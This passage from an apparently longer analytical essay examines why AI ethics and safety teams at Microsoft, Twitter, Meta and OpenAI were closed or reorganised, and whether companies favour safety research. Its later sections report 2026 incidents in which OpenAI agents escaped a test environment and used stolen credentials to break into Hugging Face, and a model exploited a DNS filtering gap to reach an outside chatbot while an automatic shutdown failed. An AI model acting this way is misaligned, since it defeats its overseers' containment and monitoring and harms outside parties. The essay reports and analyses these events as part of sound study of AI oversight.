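One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, the team found that a prompt naming only an artist and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". In a 2022 memo, the team warned that the tool could harm artists and people with a financial stake in their work, and that their complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. The team also thought few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train a model on their work.

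OpenAI had changed its terms of service that year to give users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The team also called it "ethically suspect" to tell users they owned an image if the model had in effect copied somebody else's.

The memo's proposed remedies included blocking prompts that named living artists and building a marketplace that offered an artist's own work for sale whenever a user searched for that artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the same month it shrank the team. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before the launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff.

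Both statements can be true, because Microsoft may have made other changes that it considered sufficient. The reply that Platformer reported did not specify any, so outsiders cannot judge whether they dealt with the copying of living artists. The team had at least identified a real commercial risk. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a competing image generator, accusing it of training on more than 12 million Getty images without permission.

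In about May 2022, ethicists and other Microsoft employees also warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, a month before it closed the ethics and society team.

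### Comparing the teams with the company-wide rate

One simple explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then laid many of them off, including some who worked on ethics. Joshua White, a finance professor at Vanderbilt University, blamed much of Microsoft's round of layoffs on "overexuberance in hiring" in an interview published by Fortune (2023). If this explanation is right, ethics teams should have been cut about as heavily as comparable teams.

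The company-wide rate of job cuts is easiest to calculate for Microsoft. Its chief executive, Nadella (2023), announced in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* that the company would cut 10,000 jobs by the end of March 2023, a period that included the ethics and society team's last meeting. Microsoft (2022) had reported about 221,000 full-time employees in its annual filing to the US financial regulator, so the cut came to about 4.5% of the workforce.

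Twitter cut about 3,700 of its roughly 7,500 employees (49%), according to Popular Science's *Elon Musk is axing entire departments at Twitter*. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, or 13% of its workforce according to VentureBeat, and announced 10,000 more cuts the following March.

| Team | Size before it closed | What happened to the members | Job cuts across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | Unknown | All but one lost their jobs | 49%, in the same round |
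| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About 24 | Most moved to product teams | 13%, two months after the team closed |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Unknown | Some lost their jobs in 2023, and the rest moved that November | 13% in late 2022, then 10,000 more jobs in 2023 |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 7, down from 30 in 2020 | Most moved in or before October 2022, and the last seven lost their posts in March 2023 | 4.5%, in the same round |

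Microsoft cut all seven members of the team but fewer than one in twenty of its employees overall. If it had chosen people at random, each of the seven would have had a 10,000 in 221,000 chance of losing their job, and the odds of all seven going would have been about one in 2.6 billion. That makes random selection very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an ordinary layoff, which can eliminate whole teams.

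The calculation is wrong because it treats the seven losses as independent events, when Microsoft removed the whole team in one decision. If Microsoft had made all its cuts by closing randomly chosen teams until it reached 10,000 people, any particular team would have had about a 4.5% chance of being closed, or one in 22, whether it had seven members or seventy.

Microsoft's actual method lay somewhere between picking individuals at random and picking whole teams at random. If, say, a fifth of the lost jobs came from closing entire teams, any one team would have had about a one in 110 chance of being closed. That is still unlikely, but more than twenty million times likelier than the first calculation implies.

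Journalists also look for ethics teams that have closed and seldom write about those that have survived. If ten companies each had an ethics team with a one-in-22 chance of closing, the chance that at least one would close would be about 37%. Multiplying the odds across Twitter, Meta and Microsoft would repeat the original mistake of treating the cuts as independent. The same economic downturn affected all three companies, and they may have influenced each other. Katie Paul, director of the research group Tech Transparency Project, argued that Twitter's early cuts "provided cover" for other companies (Duffy, 2023, *'It's an especially bad time'*).

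The result also depends on who counts as ethics staff. If Microsoft had "hundreds" of people working on responsible AI, meaning at least 200, the loss of seven was at most 3.5% of them, below the company-wide rate. But Microsoft did not explain how it counted them. The total may include engineers who worked on responsible AI only part of the time, and other responsible-AI staff may have lost their jobs in the same round.

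The industry-wide figures have a similar weakness. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* cites a Financial Times estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter had cut dozens of ethics staff, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of people who lost technology jobs. Companies employed few ethics staff to begin with, so these cuts could still have affected a large share of the profession.

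### Other teams that closed

Managers choose which teams to cut deliberately, so a better test is to look at which other teams they closed entirely. At Microsoft these included the teams behind AltspaceVR, a virtual-reality meeting place, and the Mixed Reality Toolkit, which helped developers write software for headsets. The toolkit's team had been due to release a new version the next month, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has laid off entire teams behind Virtual, Mixed Reality, and HoloLens* (2023). Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Makes Drastic Cuts to Mixed Reality and VR Teams* (2023) reported that Finn Sinclair, a Microsoft developer, had confirmed on Twitter that the company eliminated the entire toolkit team.

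Meta closed a 50-person machine-learning research team called Probability in its November 2022 layoffs. The team worked on statistical modelling, recommendations and computer chip design. Georgios Gousios, a former member, compared it to an elite military squad and told VentureBeat that it invented tools to make other teams more efficient. Probability did not work on ethics, and outside researchers admired it. But it shared a weakness with the ethics teams, because its benefits appeared in other people's products and often only years later.

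Twitter closed its human rights, accessibility and curation teams along with the ethics team. The accessibility team had worked on image descriptions for people with poor sight, and the curation team had highlighted events and added context to them. The communications department reportedly shrank to two people. In December 2022 Twitter dismissed about 30 more employees, half of them from its policy team, according to Robison (2022). Popular Science's list of closures, compiled partly from former employees' tweets, may overrepresent teams that outsiders cared about. Even so, it shows that Twitter was willing to cut many kinds of work that brought in no money directly.

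Layoff rates also vary widely within a company. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, estimated that Meta's 2022 round removed about 10% of its software engineers but up to half of some recruiting teams, because the company planned to hire few people the next year. Zuckerberg then announced that the 2023 round would restore "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles". A philosopher or policy specialist at Meta therefore probably faced a higher risk of being laid off than the average employee, whatever executives thought of ethics.

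Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, gave Duffy a reason more specific to these teams. She suggested that chief executives had begun to ask whether the investment in safety and ethics staff was worth it, since companies had built up those teams after 2016 and were still being criticized. A company that had hired such people to improve its reputation would have had little reason to keep them once it decided they weren't improving it.

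### How far ordinary layoffs explain the cuts

The explanation fits Twitter best. When a company cuts half its workforce, often by whole departments, any given team has a roughly even chance of being cut. Musk may still have singled out the ethics team. Its members had predicted that he would close it, and Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat that the decision was consistent with what Twitter's new leaders had indicated about ethics and trust. But Musk had reportedly considered dismissing 75% of all employees, so many people on other teams also had reason to expect to lose their jobs. Bove wrote that the ethics team was cut days before the main layoffs, which would suggest special treatment, but according to Gizmodo's report from the time, it was dismissed on the first evening of the general cuts.

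Layoff rates are mostly irrelevant to what happened to Meta's teams. The company disbanded Responsible Innovation two months before its first mass layoff and split up Responsible AI months after announcing its second. Most members of both teams stayed. At the 13% layoff rate of November 2022, Responsible Innovation would have lost about three of its two dozen members, and Meta's statement that "most" remained is consistent with a loss of that size or larger. Because Meta kept many of the members, a need to save on salaries explains little of its decision to break up the teams.

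Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a general round of layoffs in which it also closed other small teams. Nadella had written in a memo that the company would move money and talent towards areas of long-term growth and withdraw from others. Two of the other closures, AltspaceVR and the Mixed Reality Toolkit, were in a field that Microsoft was leaving. The ethics and society team, however, examined the risks of Microsoft's AI products, and the company was expanding in AI, which Nadella had called the next major wave of computing in the same memo.

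The explanation fits the earlier stage poorly, because the team fell from about 30 people to seven by October 2022, three months before Nadella announced the general layoffs. Overhiring cannot account for it either, because the team was at its largest in 2020, and Microsoft's workforce grew by 36% between June 2020 and June 2022. In October, Montgomery attributed the change to the hurry to ship products. Most of those who moved stayed on Microsoft's payroll.

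## The view that companies favour safety research over ethics research

Several people who lost their jobs in these episodes believe that technology companies are comfortable with researchers who worry about a future superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people), but not with researchers who criticise their current products. Gebru, Mitchell, Hanna and Chowdhury have all made versions of this argument. So have Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the Google protests against Project Maven and later became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and lead author of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They mostly discuss the ideas that companies promote and seldom how companies staff their teams, so a reader has to piece together the argument about teams from their essays and interviews.

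### The case for the view

Ethics researchers study products that people already use, so their findings often amount to accusations against the seller. Bender and Hanna's Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care among the harms of AI tools already on the market. Victims may be able to sue the companies that sold these tools. Gebru's paper was awkward for Google for the same reason, because it dealt with large language models, a line of research that MIT Technology Review (2020) described as "core to Google's business".

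On this view, safety researchers mostly study machines that don't exist yet, so their findings expose no one to a lawsuit. Bender and Hanna accuse corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that the heads of AI companies present their systems as superintelligent when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are. She said they also lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". Gebru and Torres had earlier argued in the journal First Monday that people trying to build human-level AI use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

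In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru also called the safety agenda a "secular religion" that appeals to large corporations and the billionaires who fund it, because "you're not telling them that they shouldn't be billionaires". In her account, they are instead asked to put their money and intellect into saving humanity, which makes the people they exploit now seem a minor concern. Her example was Elon Musk, whose company faced a racial discrimination case over its treatment of workers.

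Alignment research can also pay for itself by improving a company's products. Critics say little about this, but the history of chatbots is good evidence for their view. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI made models of this kind the default for its customers. It also reported that the method had reduced toxic output a little but had not improved results on tests for bias, a central concern of ethics researchers.

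Warnings about powerful AI may also be good publicity. Gebru and Mitchell wrote in 2022 that companies were promoting the idea that their models could reason and understand, and that "there are profit motives for these narratives" (AlterNet, *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence*, 2022). In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan summarises Bender and Hanna's later argument that predictions of doom are hype too, because they imply that AI has extraordinary powers and portray its makers as heroes. Chowdhury mocked the same attitude in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). In her paraphrase, the builders of a technology that could kill everyone say that "the only people skilled to address this work are us".

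Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures. The card includes an alarming story about the model's behaviour but leaves out the prompts and interventions by the people running the test. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and Quanta suggests that such stories are the best advertising a company could have.

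If this view is right, a company gains from employing safety researchers but risks lawsuits and bad press by employing ethics researchers, so it will tolerate criticism from the safety researchers and sooner or later get rid of the ethics researchers. "The moment you push a little hard, you're out," Gebru said of her own experience in a talk reported by MIT Sloan.

### The exchange with Geoffrey Hinton

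In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google after a decade to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on machines that were becoming more intelligent than people and might take control, according to KTVZ. When the interviewer, Jake Tapper, raised Gebru's case, Hinton answered that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of such machines taking over.

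Whittaker replied the same week in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She found it "stunning" that anyone could say this about harms that fall mainly on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me. I have millions of dollars". She also complained that he had not supported colleagues who took risks earlier, and argued that senior figures tacitly endorse a company's punishment of its critics when they stay silent about it. On Twitter she wrote that she did not dispute that AI posed risks. According to Thalen, in *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, the pattern annoyed her because women had raised the alarm years before and had been "pushed out for doing so".

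Mitchell told the Associated Press that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to pass over the discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography that AI was already spreading "to worry about something farther off" (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Gebru later recalled that Hinton had called her concerns "minuscule" beside his own, but his actual words were milder.

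Hinton softened his position when he spoke to Rolling Stone. He still called the replacement of humans as the most intelligent beings the more serious threat to humanity, but said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He said he had not commented on Gebru's firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it and he had never dealt with her at Google.

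Part of the quarrel was about the word "existential". Hinton meant a threat to the survival of the species, while Whittaker meant a threat to the lives of particular people, and both kinds of threat can be real. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, told O'Brien that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. Hinton and Whittaker also disagreed about the facts. Whittaker said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness" and that people could still unplug the servers. This did not quite answer Hinton's warning, which was about intelligence and control, because a machine would not need to be conscious to outwit the people who could unplug it.

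The exchange is weaker evidence of how companies treat their critics. Hinton did not work on a safety team, and he resigned before he raised the alarm, so Google never had to decide whether to tolerate his warnings. Thalen notes that he also declined to criticise the company. The contrast with Gebru mainly shows that the public listened more readily to an eminent man than to the women who had spoken earlier. Hinton's belief that he had to leave to speak freely is slight evidence against the idea that companies readily tolerate safety warnings.

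### Safety findings about products on sale

The claim that safety researchers study only future machines was more accurate in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues wrote about an imaginary cleaning robot, than it is in 2026. Safety staff now test models shortly before release, and their results can delay a launch, as Anthropic's did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In October 2026 former employees of AI companies warned New York City Council about losing control of AI. According to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was, and one former employee said that current safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". That complaint is about products on the market, much like the complaints ethics researchers make.

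A dangerous model may even be a bigger commercial problem than a biased one. Under most companies' safety frameworks, a biological weapons risk can delay a release but a finding of bias cannot. Supporters of the view could fairly reply that companies wrote those frameworks, chose the thresholds and generally decide whether a model has crossed them. But a company that wanted only commercially harmless safety research would have had no reason to tie launches to the results.

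The two fields also differ less in commercial value than they seem to. Face-analysis software that fails on Black women is a worse product, and its maker gains by fixing it. Some safety work brings in no money. For example, testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack does not make the model more useful to an ordinary customer. The commercial argument therefore explains why companies like research that improves a product's behaviour, but some ethics research does this and much safety research does not.

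### Whether warnings benefit the companies

Some people outside Gebru's circle share her suspicion about motives. In September 2026, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour with their warnings and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). If so, the warnings have had mixed success. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

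Not every AI company wants the publicity that warnings of doom bring. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models, told O'Brien in 2023 that talk of extinction was "detached from the reality" of what the models could do and harmed practical policymaking. Andrew Ng made a similar objection to the word "safety". If warnings of doom sold products, more sellers would presumably issue them. They are probably more useful to a company raising money to build the most powerful model than to one trying to sell a dependable tool to banks and hospitals.

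The theory also risks being impossible to disprove. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up their apocalyptic rhetoric because of their coming stock market listings and the defence contracts they wanted. She then said they were using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to list. Both could be true at different times, but if a company's warnings count as self-serving whether or not it lists its shares, its behaviour cannot be evidence against the theory.

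A warning that AI is dangerous can flatter the companies that build it and still be true. Bender and Hanna based their charge of hype partly on the claim that language models cannot reason, which has become much harder to defend as the models have improved. The view that companies favour safety research doesn't depend on that claim, however, because an executive could sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer discussing that danger to facing a discrimination lawsuit.

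A better test is whether companies accept safety warnings that go against their own interests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Less than two months later, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development, within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes their new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost".

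This episode can support either side. The Google employees who protested about Gebru got no more influence over products, whereas the people who signed the 2026 letter saw their employers publicly take up a similar cause, which looks like favouritism. But the letter was addressed to the government and did not ask any manager to reverse a decision, so it was easier for a company to accept. On the other hand, slower development would be an expensive concession if the companies carried it out. A company that valued safety research only for its convenience would not want to make that concession, though it could endorse the idea without giving up much.

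### Timing

The view does not fit the years between 2020 and 2023 well, because few companies then had a large alignment team to favour. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that people who worried about superintelligence had been "fringe" ten years earlier, that many in the field had laughed at Musk's warnings, and that she had been able to avoid the subject until the last few years. Until recently, Hinton had thought that superintelligence was at least 30 years away.

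Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned DeepMind, which had safety researchers, when Google forced Gebru out. But the emails that Platformer published are about diversity and the review of papers, not a competing research agenda. Twitter ran a social network and had little reason to employ an alignment team. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, more than two months before the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team after that statement, but its best-known AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed fears of extinction, which makes Meta an unlikely example of a company that favours safety research.

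The earlier closures suggest that companies found ethics staff inconvenient or dispensable, but they can't show that the same companies would have treated safety staff better. Supporters can still argue that the preference developed later. After a public row with its ethics researchers, a company might well have decided to replace them with safety researchers once concern about superintelligence became respectable. That is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from after 2023.

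### How far Google's conduct can stand for the industry

Most people who make this argument have worked at Google, and their testimony is strongest about that company. Whittaker's case shows that it is hard to generalise even about Google. She left in 2019 after helping to lead protests about sexual harassment and military work. According to Time, she said that Google had retaliated and forced her to give up her work on AI ethics, which Google denied doing in retaliation. She explained her departure by the threat to revenue: "You don't mess with the money like that and not get pushed out." A safety researcher who threatened a large contract could expect the same treatment. Google's managers also softened the alignment paper on recommender systems to protect the company's products.

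Gebru's account of Anthropic, a very different company, implies a different cause. She says that it got hundreds of millions of dollars from backers linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has directed much of its money to preventing AI disasters. If Anthropic's founders and funders chose safety because they believed in it, the company's priorities may have nothing to do with convenience. A company whose leaders believe in the danger should be willing to keep paying for safety research when it becomes expensive, at least for a time, whereas one that values the research because it is harmless should lose interest.

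### What the view predicts

If companies favour safety research over ethics research, safety teams should keep their staff and powers under the same pressure that makes ethics teams lose theirs. If deadlines are the real cause of those losses, any team that delays a launch should be at risk, in either field. If companies are simply moving specialists into product groups, ethics staff should keep their influence there after their central team closes.

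A fair test would compare a safety team and an ethics team at the same company, facing the same deadline or budget cut. It would also track formal powers as well as jobs, since a safety team that grew but lost its power to delay a release would support only half of the prediction. OpenAI's disbanding of several safety teams counts against the view. So does Hinton's 2025 comment that the big technology companies, including his former employer, were putting short-term profits ahead of safety, according to TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever*.

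The convenience argument also applies to individual researchers. If companies tolerate safety research because it leaves their products alone, they should stop tolerating a safety researcher who finds a serious fault in a model that is already earning money. An ethics researcher whose findings help to sell a product should be fairly secure. Companies would then be choosing between critics according to how much money their findings cost the company, and the team's label would matter only because, for some years, ethics researchers' findings were usually the ones that cost more.

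## The view that product deadlines override ethics and safety alike

If companies choose which critics to support by how much the criticism costs them, safety teams can expect to lose that support once their work becomes expensive. Several former OpenAI employees say they saw this happen. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit the month before, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused on the dangers of AGI.

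People who hold this view think companies put the next launch ahead of both ethics and safety, rather than ranking safety above ethics. They think ethics teams such as Microsoft's suffered first because those teams were the ones objecting to products in 2022.

Managers might close a team because it delays a launch. Or they might have nothing against the team but let product work take its staff, computing power and attention. Critics of OpenAI tend to treat these two claims as one, although they need different evidence.

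OpenAI is the obvious test case for this view because it has employed researchers on long-term safety since its founding, and its charter commits it to developing AGI for everyone's benefit. If safety work gave way to product deadlines even there, indifference to safety can hardly be the reason. But OpenAI is only one company, and much of the testimony comes from former employees who left unhappy.

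### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023–2026

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It gave the team four years to find a way to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Such systems would be hard to control because people train models partly by judging their answers, which stops working once nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. In one experiment, the team used a weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, in place of the human judge. It trained GPT-4 on that model's answers, including the mistakes, and found that GPT-4 still performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

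Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team within days. Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research, much as Microsoft had said ethics work was moving into its product groups. This was partly true, since Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also set up a committee to make recommendations on safety and security.

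Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He didn't think anyone had organised the departures. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments increasingly influenced what staff could publish. Google's ethics researchers had made a similar complaint about lawyers and public relations staff. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

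The departures had other causes too. Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, so Sutskever's position would have been difficult whatever he worked on. John Schulman, a co-founder whom Goldman lists among the departures, went to Anthropic to focus on alignment, but wrote that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had resigned.

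The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AGI. In October 2024, its leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that the team would break up. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. He wanted to be independent and to publish more freely than the company's review process allowed, and he did not blame a product deadline. OpenAI said it supported his decision. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams.

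OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Despite its name, the team did not do alignment research. In early 2026 the company disbanded it and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company that summer. The team had no power over products, so its closure is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people who obstruct a launch.

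Johannes Heidecke's departure in July 2026 is more relevant because he ran safety systems, the part of OpenAI that works on safeguards for the models it releases. Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him. Such an executive has to weigh safety objections against the progress of their own research. By August, though, OpenAI was still using the title, calling Saachi Jain its head of safety.

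Heidecke left during a wider change of management. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and the head of ethics among the departures. It also lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had taken leave for health reasons. One of Axios' sources called the changes a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was taking a larger role in running the company, presented them as a change of focus. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Those plans may have put safety staff at a disadvantage, but the reorganisation was not aimed only at them, since the chief revenue officer left too.

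The clearest known example of deadline pressure involves OpenAI's Preparedness team, founded in late 2023 to test for catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the team's tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

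In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) states that senior staff in existing teams took over the team's work. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company called the change streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. OpenAI then denied disbanding the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

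OpenAI does not dispute that it has divided the work by subject, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the team still exists in name. The reorganisation may still matter. Constantin points out that no single team now has the whole picture, so a cybersecurity specialist may miss a danger that also depends on a model's knowledge of biology.

Only the Preparedness team and Heidecke's staff regularly produced findings that could delay a release. Superalignment studied AI systems that did not exist yet, AGI Readiness gave advice, and Mission Alignment spread the company's message. The claim that OpenAI closes teams for holding up launches therefore depends mainly on the Preparedness team, whose closure the company denies. There is better evidence that product work drew resources away from long-term research, at least in 2024. Leike and Kokotajlo complained of this, and many of their colleagues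 left.

OpenAI's safety staff also fared better than the ethics staff Twitter and Microsoft had laid off. OpenAI moved people to other teams, which it could afford to do because it was growing quickly, and it had good reason to keep researchers its competitors wanted to hire.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. It reported that the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

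OpenAI replied on X the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what the researchers had shared.

Korbak gave the most detail. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its most serious known accident. In July 2026, a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

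Balesni worked with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor what AI systems do. The letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

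Korbak's job may well have included talking to METR, and he may still have told it something that OpenAI had not cleared. Companies commonly limit what their outside investigators can see. A company in trouble might also interpret those limits strictly when an employee is too helpful to the investigator. OpenAI has not described the material or the policy in enough detail to show which explanation is right.

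Neither side has said that the researchers delayed a launch. Balesni's charge is about the company's interests in general, so the case only indirectly supports the view that deadlines override safety. It is better evidence of how much freedom OpenAI would give staff to decide what to tell outsiders.

### Comparison with Google in 2020

Google said that Timnit Gebru had resigned, whereas OpenAI said it had removed the three for breaking rules about information. In this respect their case is closer to Margaret Mitchell's dismissal for moving files.

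Gebru accused Google of censorship and discrimination. The OpenAI researchers accused their employer of putting its corporate interests before safety, but did not allege discrimination. Outsiders can check much more of Gebru's case, because her paper and several of the emails are public. For the OpenAI case, they have the company's short statement and the researchers' letter and posts. They can therefore be fairly confident that Google acted against a piece of research, but much less confident about why OpenAI acted.

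Colleagues also seem to have reacted differently. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, whereas the OpenAI researchers wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" in ways that had been normal until then. That claim comes from three people who no longer worked there, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it in public. But OpenAI staff had been willing to sign an open letter about slowing AI down only three months earlier.

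### When safety concerns stopped work

The best evidence against the view is that OpenAI halted training of its models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Its future products depended on that training, and at the time it was competing with Anthropic and preparing to list its shares.

The first restrictions followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

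On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is a level of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to pause development of any model that reached this level until it had worked out further safeguards.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Companies use this method, which rewards a model for doing well on tasks, to turn language models into capable agents. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over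 safety.

The company said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring system would use about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. It also moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments before other research, which gave safety researchers priority access to a scarce resource for a few weeks. Two years earlier, Leike had complained that other work took priority over safety.

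OpenAI also gave safety staff a limited power to stop work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This power applies to training and testing and gives them no authority over releases, but they can use it without first persuading a product manager.

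The new arrangements failed an early test. On 20 September a research model that should have been offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and someone stopped the run by hand after another two and a half hours. Under the August rules, staff should probably have stopped it within half an hour.

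OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and stopped running them with tools. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers continued as usual, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during the pause. The paper proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers the same week. A company can evidently stop expensive work over a safety problem and still punish employees for how they discuss safety with outsiders.

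### Whether ethics teams have stopped work on this scale

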